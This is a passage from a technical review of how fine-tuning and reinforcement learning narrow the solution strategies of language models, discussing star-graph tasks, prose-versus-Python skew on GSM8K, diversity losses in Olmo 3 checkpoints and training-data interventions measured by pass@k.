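Later work supports this diagnosis. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) used graphs with five branches. Ordinary left-to-right models stayed at about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing. Several diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in other orders, became nearly perfect. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of how well models plan without writing down their steps, tests only whether models can identify the first node on the correct branch, because the rest of the path is trivial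 once they have found that node.

### Forward and reverse solutions

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and a one-billion-parameter EvoLM model, on 6,400 of these problems for 16 epochs and tested them on 1,000 others. Coverage shrank over the epochs when the training solutions ran forward. They attribute the loss to the fork, which the reverse solutions don't contain.

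They also measured the models' confidence at the fork. They gave each model the problem and the opening of a forward solution, up to the number of its first step, and recorded the probability of each possible next variable. This shows directly how a model splits its probability between the branches, without sampling.

Confidence rose sharply during training, and the models became nearly certain of their favoured branch whether or not it was correct. They still did not pick the correct branch reliably. A model that can't tell which of the two branches is right should give each a probability of one half.

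The effect on coverage depends on how strongly a model favours one branch. The table is for a hypothetical model that favours the correct branch on half of the problems and makes no mistakes after the fork.

| Probability of the favoured branch | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

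Single-sample accuracy is the same in every row. At 64 samples, a probability of 0.9 barely reduces the benefit of repeated sampling, while 0.999 removes nearly all of it.

*Reasoning modes* argues that forward and reverse solutions belong to the same underlying task, so any difference in behaviour must come from the decision points. This is a little too strong, because the steps themselves also involve different work. A forward solution computes a number at each step, while a reverse solution rewrites an expression. And if reverse solutions let a model answer almost every problem on the first attempt, further samples can change its coverage very little. The measurements at the fork are better evidence for the hypothesis, because they show the model committing to wrong branches exactly where predicted.

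The star graph also differs from a choice between strategies. One of its branches is always a dead end, so the ideal model would give the correct branch a probability of 1, whereas prose and Python may both lead to the answer.

### The same pattern under reinforcement learning

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They fine-tuned models for one epoch on either forward or reverse solutions, then applied GRPO. Coverage shrank in the models trained on forward solutions but held up in those trained on reverse ones.

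This result is slightly surprising, because reinforcement learning provides information that imitation doesn't. An answer that takes the wrong branch gets no reward, so the model could in principle learn to choose correctly.

There are probably two obstacles. If a model gives the wrong branch a probability of 0.99 on some problem, all eight answers in a group will take that branch 92% of the time. Their scores are then equal, and the model learns nothing from them. If the model still uses both branches, the reward favours the correct one on that training problem, and the model can raise its score by memorising which branch was correct there. It then has no general rule for choosing a branch on new problems, just as after fine-tuning on one solution per problem.

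The result therefore extends the hypothesis beyond cross-entropy training, although the cause may differ. When a problem has two equally common solutions in the training data, cross-entropy loss is lowest if the model uses each half the time. A model rewarded for correct answers gains no reward from keeping a second strategy once it has one that always succeeds.

### Prose and Python solutions to the same problems

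For the experiment on word problems, Nguyen and colleagues used GSM8K. They took the Python solutions, written by the language model Mixtral-8x7B, from the public dataset OpenMathInstruct-1 and the prose solutions from its successor, OpenMathInstruct-2. They then arranged the solutions into two datasets in the ways described above, each with equal numbers of Python and prose solutions.

The experiments involved training Qwen2.5-0.5B and two EvoLM models, with one and four billion parameters. At each stage of training, each model generated 64 answers to every question in the GSM8K test set, with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. The table shows the results by number of epochs.

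| | One style per problem | Both styles for every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Python's share of the training solutions | 50% | 50% |
| pass@1 | rises throughout | stable |
| pass@k for large k | rises, then falls sharply | drops slightly |
| Python's share of answers to each question | moves towards 0 or 1 | stays near the middle |

With one style per problem, pass@k fell most steeply at the largest values of k. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best pass@1 would therefore have chosen a late one that had already lost much of its coverage.

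The last row of the table comes from histograms like those introduced at the start, which show the share of answers in one style for each test question. In the one-style design, the histograms developed a peak at each end because the model answered some questions mostly in prose and others mostly in Python.

Wu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their balanced Countdown data. The GSM8K experiment also shows that the skew grows over repeated passes through the data, as Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments with image classifiers had suggested it might. And it shows that the same balance of styles can produce an even mix on each problem if the solutions are arranged differently.

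The histograms are direct evidence of skew, but the pass@k results are only indirect evidence that the skew hurts performance. Always using Python on a question does no harm if prose would have solved it equally often. Coverage could have fallen because prose and Python solve different questions, or because the models also lost variety within each style. Measuring pass@k separately for prose answers and Python answers would distinguish these effects.

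The rise in pass@1 doesn't establish that the skew was informed, because the models may also have become better at carrying out both styles.

### What differs between the two designs

Because both datasets are half prose and half Python, the overall share of each style can't explain the different results. But two datasets with the same number of solutions can't also have the same number of distinct problems if one has one solution per problem and the other has two. Two thousand solutions would cover 2,000 problems in the first and only 1,000 in the second. Ju and colleagues also kept the number of solutions equal rather than the number of problems, comparing 300 problems that had one solution each with 100 problems that had three.

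Nguyen and colleagues say they changed only the distribution of the styles, which suggests that they too kept the number of solutions equal. If so, the models trained on both styles kept their coverage despite seeing fewer distinct problems, which makes the result stronger. If they instead kept the number of problems equal, those models had twice as many solutions to learn from, which could account for part of their advantage in pass@k. But extra solutions wouldn't explain the histograms well, because more data with one style per problem gives a model more arbitrary choices to memorise and doesn't by itself make its shares of the two styles even.

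A second solution may also preserve variety in more than style. A model that sees the same single solution to a problem in every epoch can memorise its wording, order of steps and choice of variables, which is harder with two solutions. Nguyen and colleagues also saw pass@k fall late in training on part of MetaMathQA, where they did not deliberately mix prose with code, so coverage can fall without such a mixture. Sampling from varied first tokens recovered much of that drop.

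Top-p sampling at 0.95 probably enlarged the measured skew, because it can remove a rare style entirely. Nguyen and colleagues used the same sampling settings for both designs, so the settings can't explain why only one became skewed, but the loss of coverage might have been smaller without top-p.

Rejection sampling, which filters solutions for correctness, can't by itself explain why one design produced skew and the other didn't, because both designs draw on the same two collections of solutions. How much of the skew was arbitrary depends on how each problem in the one-style dataset got its style. If the style was chosen at random, it carried no information about the problem, and any strong preference the models learned was arbitrary. If some problems got prose because Mixtral had no correct program for them, harder problems would more often have had prose solutions. The models could have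 learned that pattern, in which case part of their skew would be informed.

The dataset with both styles removes these two sources of skew at once, because each problem has one prose solution and one Python solution, regardless of the success rates of the models that wrote them. This shows that the arrangement of solutions can prevent skew, but not how much of the skew in the other design came from each source.

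The Python and prose solutions come from different datasets, so they may also differ in accuracy, length and level of detail. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the designs, which use the same material, but the "Python" style here also includes Mixtral's particular way of writing.

### What the incidental cues might be

The histograms show that a model commits to a style, but not what in the question triggers the choice. In a word problem, the trigger could be the names, the size of the numbers, the length or the phrasing. In the star-graph task, it could be the order in which the prompt lists the two equations that start from the central variable. This order is an incidental cue, because shuffling the equations doesn't change the answer.

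One way to identify a cue is to plant it, as *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) did in a study of AI agents that can call either web search or Python. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each training run, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. They report that 1,000 examples were enough for the agents to develop shortcuts reliably, even though the content of the questions was already a good basis for choosing a tool.

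Those agents learned by reinforcement, so the result doesn't transfer directly to fine-tuning on examples. But the same method would work on GSM8K. A researcher could add a harmless phrase to every training problem that has a Python solution, then add it to some test questions and remove it from others. If the model used Python more often when the phrase was present, it would be using the phrase as a cue. Cues can also arise within the answer. In distilled reasoning models, for example, a different opening word can change how the model reasons.

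When every training problem has both a prose and a Python solution, each name, number and phrase in the questions appears equally often with both styles, so none of them helps the model predict the style. Memorising the questions doesn't help either, though it does when each problem has only one style.

*How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) describes a similar incentive to memorise in models that predict the next state of an environment. If no situation occurs twice in the training data, a model can get a lower training loss by memorising the one outcome recorded for each situation than by predicting the true range of outcomes. To memorise them, it needs some feature that identifies the situation. The study uses a different loss, which compares several predictions with the real outcome and counts only the nearest, but memorising lowers it for the same reason.

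### How well the nearest-neighbour model predicts the result

The nearest-neighbour learner described earlier reproduces the contrast between the two designs. It uses each style half the time on every new problem if each training problem is solved in both styles, but its split varies from problem to problem if each training problem is solved in only one.

The learner explains the shape of the skewed histograms less well. Its histograms peak at both ends only if it copies a single neighbour. With three neighbours, all three agree on only a quarter of new problems, so most of the shares are one-third or two-thirds. A language model presumably draws on more than one training problem when it chooses a style, yet the models' shares in the one-style design moved towards 0 and 1.

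A likely reason is that language models add up scores and convert the total into probabilities, so independent cues multiply the odds. Suppose a question has ten features that each double the odds of one style, with eight favouring Python and two favouring prose. Averaging them as votes would give Python 80%, but multiplying the odds gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%. A model can therefore become very confident by combining many weak, coincidental cues. Longer training can strengthen each cue, which fits with the peaks growing over the epochs.

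Experiments with human data by Skobelev and colleagues are consistent with the result for both styles. The researchers fine-tuned four models on human-written programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems, and compared the structure of 32 generated programs per problem with that of human ones. Before fine-tuning, the models' median collision ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 means that a model's programs resemble one another as much as people's do. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, all four ratios were closer to 1, including those of models whose programs had been more varied than people's.

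On three opinion surveys, the median ratio for all four models stayed within 10% of 1 once they had seen about 3,000 answers. The longest survey had 376 questions, so this was an average of about eight or more answers per question. With less data, fine-tuning could push the ratio further from 1, and one model's ratio rose to 2.22 on the longest survey before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues varied the amount of data but not its arrangement, so their results don't show whether the models would have been as varied if the same number of answers had been spread over questions that never repeat.

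## Measurements: how diversity falls during fine-tuning and in released models

The Countdown and GSM8K experiments used training data designed to reveal which strategy a model chooses. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning runs and released models usually measure something broader, such as pass@k or the general variety of a model's answers. They show that fine-tuned models often lose variety, and sometimes coverage, but are weaker evidence about the cause.

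### Coverage over successive epochs

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The model learned to give each answer without any working. The table shows its coverage of 500 other problems after each epoch.

| Epoch | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
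|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

After the last epoch, 7.4% of the model's attempts succeeded, but on more than half of the problems all 256 samples failed. Its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of problems, because 256 samples would almost never all fail if the model solved every problem in 7.4% of attempts. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model also lost coverage.

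Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to overconfidence. How confident a model should be depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right, and the first has a 70% chance of being right. With one attempt, the model should always give the first answer. With two independent attempts, it should give the first answer with probability 0.70 on each attempt, and with ten, 0.52. Chen and colleagues prove general limits of this kind, which show that a model must keep its confidence low to do best over many attempts.

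To measure confidence, they generated an answer by always choosing the most likely token, then recorded the probability the model gave that answer. This probability rose with each epoch, and by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. When a highly confident answer was wrong, more samples would mostly repeat it. They limited this rise in confidence with a training loss based on coverage.

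They also examined which training problems were responsible. At two points in the first epoch, they took batches of problems the model had not yet trained on and calculated how a small training step on each batch would change a test loss based on pass@256. At 11% of the way through the epoch, problems of every difficulty level helped. At 86%, Level 2 problems no longer helped, and the easiest problems, Level 1, did harm. This is probably because the model was already fairly confident on easy problems, so further training on them mainly made it more confident.

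If this holds more widely, rejection sampling makes the problem worse, because it collects more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. But the calculation covers only single steps in the first epoch of one run, so it doesn't show how much of the later fall in coverage came from easy problems.

Pass@64 fell much less when the same base model learned from worked solutions. It was 51.2% after one epoch, 61.7% after three and 60.9% after five, while pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9%. The model's confidence in its most likely answer rose only slightly. The steep fall in the table comes from a model that writes no reasoning, and so makes no visible choice of strategy. That fall shows that cross-entropy training can make a model overconfident, but not that the model became overconfident about how to solve a problem.

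### Solutions that converge on the same steps

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased training problems. At several points during training, they drew 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. They measured the proportion of distinct final answers, the proportion of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the similarity of the solutions' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Variety fell by all three measures as training continued, and Dang and colleagues conclude that the model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

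The sequence of operations comes closest of these measures to identifying a strategy, but it counts two solutions as different if they do the same calculations in a different order. The measures also include wrong solutions, so measured diversity falls when the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes. This change in mistakes cannot fully explain the drop, because pass@k for larger k also fell.

The average error rate fell, but the rates on individual problems spread further apart, so the model solved more problems almost every time while still failing others almost every time. The model would produce this pattern if it increasingly favoured one strategy per problem, but also if it kept making the same mistake within the right strategy.

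Dang and colleagues compare this with a known result about linear classifiers. Once a classifier separates its training examples perfectly, doubling all its weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. A predicted probability of 0.9, for example, becomes 0.988. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, so the probabilities keep drifting towards 0 and 1 as training continues. If a language model can tell all its training problems apart, its probabilities at the token where it chooses a strategy could drift in the same way.

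They found a milder effect in a setting closer to current practice. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science and programming problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Pass@k kept improving as variety fell, though more slowly at 16 and 32 samples, so a loss of variety does not always mean a loss of coverage.

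Training for far too long does lower coverage. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three checkpoints from one fine-tuning run of a four-billion-parameter EvoLM model. The table gives their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and is zero when the model is certain.

| Checkpoint | Training loss | Average entropy per token | pass@1 | Gain from repeated sampling | Coverage |
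|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points | 23.4% |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points | 30.5% |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points | 27.0% |

The first two epochs improved both pass@1 and coverage. Thirty more epochs raised pass@1 by another 0.6 points but lowered coverage by 3.5 points. The schedule was deliberately extreme, with no reduction in the learning rate.

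Average entropy per token is a poor measure of how evenly a model chooses between strategies. A choice made at one token barely affects an average over hundreds, which is also true of the average loss per token. A model with low average entropy could therefore still be choosing evenly between strategies, and one with high average entropy could be varying only its wording.

### Released Olmo 3 models

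Karouzos and colleagues used released checkpoints from several stages of Olmo 3's training to trace where diversity disappeared. They tested 13 models of seven billion parameters each on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics to story writing. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between the embeddings of different answers to the same prompt.

The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning solutions by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. Both branches then had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

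| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues infer that learning from only two teachers narrows a model more than learning from many sources. But the Instruct branch started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Instruct fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, which supports the argument by Skobelev and colleagues that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards collapse. The number of sources may explain this recovery, but the Instruct data also differed in other ways, such as including examples of calls to software functions. In the end, both branches had lost about the same amount of diversity.

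Some of the lost variety was undesirable, because a model that makes many different mistakes also gives varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. For example, if the distance between answers fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, they would attribute 60% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to the removal of wrong ones.

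Narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. It made up 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (short programming problems) and less than 10% on HumanEval (another programming benchmark). These percentages are approximate because the calculation uses only problems with at least two correct answers, so a more accurate model may be judged on harder problems than its base model. They also depend on how diversity is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues compared program structure instead of general text embeddings, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions were very similar to one another.

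The narrowing affected the results of repeated sampling. On HumanEval, the final Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). On GSM8K, a majority vote among 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by only 0.4%, but the Think model had less room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time.

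Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was making the answers alike. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, but diversity did not recover. The loss of diversity therefore comes from the trained weights, not the answer format. They measured diversity only in the final answers, not in the reasoning.

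### The first word in distilled models

DeepSeek's R1-distilled models are smaller models fine-tuned on answers by larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe this training data as a mixture of linear answers by DeepSeek-V3, which go straight from the question to the result, and answers by DeepSeek-R1, which backtrack with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check".

The researchers fixed the first word of the reasoning and let the models continue. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, while starting with "To" led to shorter, linear reasoning. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the first word changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

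In one example, the eight-billion-parameter model was asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7. When it chose its own opening, it reasoned linearly, made a carrying error and answered 116. When it had to begin with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, checked the sum both ways and gave the correct answer, 146. Backtracking can also lead to a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Greece, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered Athens when it began with "The", but when it began with "Okay" it backtracked and answered Thessaloniki.

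The models favoured the less accurate strategy on two kinds of question, which is the opposite of informed skew. On arithmetic in unusual bases they mostly reasoned linearly, although a forced "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%. They mostly reasoned at length on questions about capital cities, where short answers were more accurate.

This is probably the clearest evidence from released models that the choice of strategy can depend on a single early token. But forcing a word doesn't show how often the model would choose it, and Nguyen and colleagues did not report how often each style appeared among repeated answers to the same question. The styles also use different amounts of computation. If a backtracking answer is five times as long as a linear one, a user could sample five linear answers with the same computation, so a fair comparison has to account for length.

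Nguyen and colleagues used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. If the first word decides between two styles, these settings together remove a style that the model would use in one out of ten answers at temperature 1.

### Reinforcement learning on a mixture of formats

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which can narrow the mix further. Reinforcement learning also works less well on a model whose outputs already vary too little. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with 2 and 32 epochs, it raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 9.1 to 17.0 for the 2-epoch checkpoint, but only from 10.0 to 14.9 for the 32-epoch checkpoint.

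In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) directly measured the shares of different solution formats as they trained models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, with a reward for each correct answer. They had first trained the models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, from scratch on mathematical text and sets of worked solutions. Of these sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct-1 contain Python programs in two recognisable formats, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains prose.

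A small model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first epoch of reinforcement learning. Its single-sample accuracy rose most during the same period, but pass@64 had declined slightly by the end.

The format that took over was not always the most common or the most accurate. One small model initially used OpenMathInstruct-1's format in 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's in 28%, but settled on TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct-1 data, the initial shares hardly changed, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct-1's format. TinyGSM's format had been more accurate at the start, and this model's final accuracy was lower. The larger model trained on all three sets settled on prose, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. In each case one format eventually dominated overall, whereas the GSM8K models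 favoured prose on some questions and Python on others.

Dang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can make a model settle on one strategy even when others are equally good. In their simplified setting, a model chooses among several good strategies and one bad one. If one good strategy happens to be chosen more often, it is rewarded more often and becomes more likely still, until it displaces the others. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, prevents this by keeping the good strategies in their original proportions relative to one another, even if those proportions were unbalanced.

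Zhao and colleagues' experiments partly support this. With a penalty ten times as strong, the small model still favoured TinyGSM's format but kept some prose solutions. Its pass@1 was about the same, and its pass@64 no longer declined.

They also tried expert iteration, a form of repeated rejection sampling, with 64 solutions per problem in each round. This shifted the models only mildly towards one format, probably because each round restarted training from the original model. Expert iteration was also consistently less accurate than reinforcement learning.

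The length of training also matters. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most updates in reinforcement learning with checkable answers cannot improve coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, with eight attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success, so a higher success rate adds nothing to pass@256. But further training still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers.

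On two harder benchmarks, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. The researchers somewhat overstate how much one success proves, because it can be luck. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will occasionally succeed within eight attempts, but all of 256 attempts will fail 77% of the time.

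The Olmo 3 results seem to conflict with the idea that reinforcement learning quickly reduces a model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. These models kept an average of 93% of the base model's semantic diversity. Training may have been too short for one strategy to dominate, or the models may have used fewer strategies without this appearing in the embeddings of their answers.

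### Measures of wording and measures of strategy

The second explanation is plausible, because common measures of diversity often miss a change of strategy. Lee and colleagues tested several measures against human judgements and GPT-5.2's grouping of solutions by approach. In their study, two correct solutions count as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools (such as algebra and geometry), set the problem up differently, or take a different point of view.

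The measures fail partly because solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their approaches differ. They restate the conditions, define the same quantities and present the answer in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' sample, the median overlap in vocabulary among correct solutions to a problem was 61%. On problems with more overlap, both word-based and embedding-based distances were much worse at detecting a change of approach.

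Rewording causes the opposite error. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These changes made solutions with the same approach look further apart than solutions with different approaches.

The measures are still useful for detecting large differences in diversity. They usually scored a set of solutions that used two approaches higher than a set that used only one, but they were much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. They should therefore detect a complete collapse onto one strategy, at least if the model's writing style stays the same. Fine-tuning usually changes the style too, which makes comparisons between checkpoints harder to interpret.

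A measure of textual variety can become misleading when a model is trained to score well on it. Lee and colleagues examined a reinforcement-learning method that rewards varied wording. The method maintained that variety, but 16 correct solutions from the three-billion-parameter model used only 1.52 different approaches on average, compared with about 1.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning. About 81% of the gain in textual variety during training came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

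A language model can judge approaches better, but it too becomes unreliable as a training target. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for the number of approaches that a Qwen judge found in its solutions. During training, the Qwen judge's count fell by 18%, while the count from a GPT judge not used in training fell by 38%.

A short calculation suggests how much of the loss in the Olmo 3 Think models could come from strategy choice. Suppose two answers with the same strategy are a distance d apart on average, and two answers with different strategies are a distance D apart. If a model uses strategy A with share w, the average distance between its answers is

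d + 2w(1 − w)(D − d).

Moving from an even mix to a single strategy lowers this from (d + D)/2 to d. That change alone could cause a 62% fall only if D were more than four times d, which is unlikely because solutions share so much text. A shift towards one of two strategies therefore can't easily explain the whole fall. The removal of wrong answers and a more uniform style probably contributed.

Even a direct comparison of strategies can be ambiguous if it covers only two solutions per problem. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained by reinforcement learning to write several lines of reasoning within one answer. They collected 1,156 pairs of these lines and asked GPT-5-mini to rate how similar the two lines in each pair were in approach, structure, technique and expression. About 62% of the pairs scored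 at least 0.9 out of 1.

Qian and colleagues call this mode collapse and warn that the result depends on the judge. Even if the ratings perfectly identified whether two independent solutions used the same one of two strategies, a model that used one strategy 74% of the time on every problem would produce the same 62% agreement, with no strong preference on any problem. A model could also produce it by always using a single strategy on some problems and mixing the two evenly on the rest. Only repeated samples from the same problem can distinguish these cases.

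The Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow such a test, because their weights and training data are public. Researchers could sample many solutions to each problem, including the reasoning, from the checkpoints before and after supervised fine-tuning, and classify them by strategy. They could then check whether the skew is strongest on problems that resemble training problems with only one kind of solution.

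## Intervention studies: changing the solutions in the training data

Nguyen and colleagues kept a model's answers mixed by giving every GSM8K problem both a prose and a Python solution. Few datasets contain two strategies that are so easy to tell apart, so other researchers have trained on more varied solutions without changing the cross-entropy loss or the sampling method. This has usually improved coverage, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. But these studies did not measure each strategy's share of the answers to individual problems, so they give only indirect evidence that less skew caused the improvement.

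### A step-by-step distance between solutions

To pick varied solutions from a large dataset, its builders need a way to measure how much two solutions differ. Distances between embeddings of the full texts are of little use, because Ju and colleagues found that nearly all pairs of solutions to the same problem scored between 0 and 0.04. Their own measure, Reasoning Path Divergence, compares short summaries instead:

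1. The starting point is the same kind of step summary as in their audit, which describes the method but leaves out the particular numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each step into a vector.
3. For each step of the shorter summary, a program finds the closest step in the longer one. It records their cosine distance, which is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction.
4. The average of these distances is the distance between the solutions.

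If the shorter summary has steps a₁ to a_m and the longer one has steps b₁ to b_n, then

D(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)).

In one example, the problem is to find the constant term of a sum of polynomial products. One solution multiplies everything out, while the other multiplies only the constant terms. The new measure gives a distance of 0.259 between them, larger than for about 87% of pairs. The full-text distance is 0.015, slightly below the middle of its range.

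The order of the steps does not affect the distance, and a solution that only adds detail to another stays close to it. The drawback is that the measure ignores any step in the longer solution with no counterpart in the shorter one, even if that step contains a new idea.

For each of 100 problems, Ju and colleagues used each of several measures to pick the most different pair of solutions. A language model then judged whether the two solutions used different methods. Its answer was yes for 53% of the pairs picked by the new measure, 40% of those picked by full-text distance and 27% of random pairs. But the model was fairly lenient. It classified the methods as different in 13 of 50 pairs that people had labelled as the same, and in 41 of 50 that people had labelled as different. Correcting for these error rates lowers 53% to about 48%, and 27% to about 2%. The correction is rough, but it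 suggests that two randomly chosen solutions to the same problem in this dataset almost always use the same method.

### Three solutions to 100 problems, or one solution to 300

Ju and colleagues then used the distance to build a training set from the 1,600 OpenThoughts3 problems they had audited. They ranked the problems by how far each problem's most unusual solution was from its other solutions, took the top 100, and chose three widely separated solutions to each. The comparison set had 300 random problems with one random solution each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on each set for 12 epochs and sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6.

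| Benchmark | pass@1, one solution | pass@1, three solutions | pass@16, one solution | pass@16, three solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 30.8% | 35.8% |
| MATH-500, Level 5 | 49.3% | 52.6% | 77.4% | 79.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.4% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 68.1% |

Pass@16 rose by 2.80 points on average and by 4.99 on AIME 2024, while pass@1 hardly changed overall. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its gain, the largest, is one or two extra problems per run. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, because two other models also improved on all three benchmarks, by averages of 2.8 and 1.9 points.

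With the total fixed at 300 solutions, pass@16 on the Level 5 problems was 78.0% with two solutions per problem, 79.3% with three, 79.1% with four and 78.5% with five. Three gave the best result, but its lead over four was less than one problem. Another model, trained for one epoch on all 16 solutions to each of 225 problems, did about as well on average as the model trained on single solutions.

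The comparison changes more than the number of solutions, because Ju and colleagues selected the 100 problems for variety and took the 300 at random. They partly separated the two effects on the Level 5 problems:

| Problems | Three solutions per problem | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 77.2% |
| Random | Chosen for variety | 77.4% |
| Chosen for variety | Random | 78.4% |
| Chosen for variety | Chosen for variety | 79.3% |

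Training on three random solutions to each of a random set of problems did no better than training on single solutions, which had scored 77.4%. This fits the earlier audit, which found that for most problems, all the solutions used the same strategy, so extra solutions usually wouldn't show the model a second one. But the choice of problems mattered more than the choice of solutions, and problems with several good methods may be better training material. Training on one solution to each of the selected problems would test that explanation.

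The trained model's own answers changed only slightly. On problems it solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the average distance between correct solutions was 0.158, compared with 0.152 for the model trained on single solutions. On easier problems, the distance fell from 0.133 to 0.126. The evidence for a higher pass@16 is therefore stronger than the evidence for more varied strategies.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) found no clear difference between training on one solution per problem and training on several. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 50 solutions by a stronger reasoning model, arranged in three ways, and tested it on 256 competition problems.

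| Training set | pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 problems, 1 solution each | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 25 problems, 2 solutions each | 20.9% | 33.6% |
| 10 problems, 5 solutions each | 21.2% | 33.2% |

The two results are compatible, because Du and colleagues did not measure pass@k for larger k, and Ju and colleagues also saw little change in pass@1. A majority vote can also miss an improvement in coverage. If a second strategy gives the right answer in 5 of 64 samples, the problem now counts as covered, but that answer will rarely win the vote. Du and colleagues also chose their solutions for correctness and length, so the five solutions to a problem may well have shared a method.

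### Varied and similar solutions to the same problems

A cleaner comparison keeps the problems fixed and changes only how much their solutions differ. In *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to collect at least ten correct solutions to each training question. They built one dataset from the most varied subset of each question's solutions and another from the most similar subset. The questions covered mathematics, short Python programs and mazes, whose solutions are lists of moves that avoid the blocked squares.

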